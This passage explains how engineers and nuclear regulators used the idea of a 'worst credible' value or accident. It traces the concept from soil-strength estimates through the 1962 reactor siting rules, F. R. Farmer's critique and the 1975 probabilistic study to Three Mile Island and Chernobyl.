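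Engineers have sometimes disagreed about what probability "worst credible" implies. Some later guidance on the observational method puts the most unfavourable value at the 0.1 per cent point, so that only one value in a thousand would be worse. A handful of soil samples is not enough to estimate that point, so engineers set it mostly by judgement.

### The maximum credible accident

Reactor regulators also used the word "credible" when deciding where companies could build nuclear power plants. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission had almost no accident record to work from, and testing a full-sized reactor to destruction would have been expensive and dangerous. It adopted the idea of a *maximum credible accident*, the most harmful one that experts considered believable. Under rules issued in 1962, applicants had to show that people outside the site would receive no more than specified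 radiation doses after an accident at least as hazardous as any credible one.

For water-cooled reactors, this usually meant a break in the largest cooling pipe. The analysis assumed that the fuel would release a large amount of radioactive material but that the containment building would hold. Accidents in which the containment also failed were considered "incredible" and did not affect the decision. The rule worked like a credible set with a sharp boundary, except that nobody had stated the credibility cut-off.

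The experts' estimates of the probability of a major release from a reactor were too far apart to settle whether such an accident was credible. A 1957 study for the Commission reported estimates ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. For 100 reactors operating for 40 years, the chance of at least one major release would be about 4 per cent at the higher estimate and about four in a million at the lower.

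As reactors grew larger in the 1960s, specialists realised that a melted core might break through the containment, so the two failures were not independent. The boundary between credible and incredible accidents then depended on whether emergency cooling would work. In 1967 the British safety specialist F. R. Farmer objected that there was no logical way to draw that boundary, and pointed out that a supposedly incredible accident could be a combination of quite ordinary events. He proposed considering the whole range of accidents and requiring larger radioactive releases to be less probable.

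A large US study published in 1975 took this approach and estimated the probability of many sequences of failures. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year and found that small leaks and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break. Critics disputed its numbers and especially the confidence placed in them. But the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 followed the kind of sequence the study had emphasised. A valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

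The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and the release of radiation was small. Its designers had planned for the wrong worst case, but the building still protected against the accident that happened, because a strong containment helps hold in radiation no matter what damages the core. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable containment, but it differed from Three Mile Island in so many other ways that we can't tell from the comparison how much harm the containment prevented.
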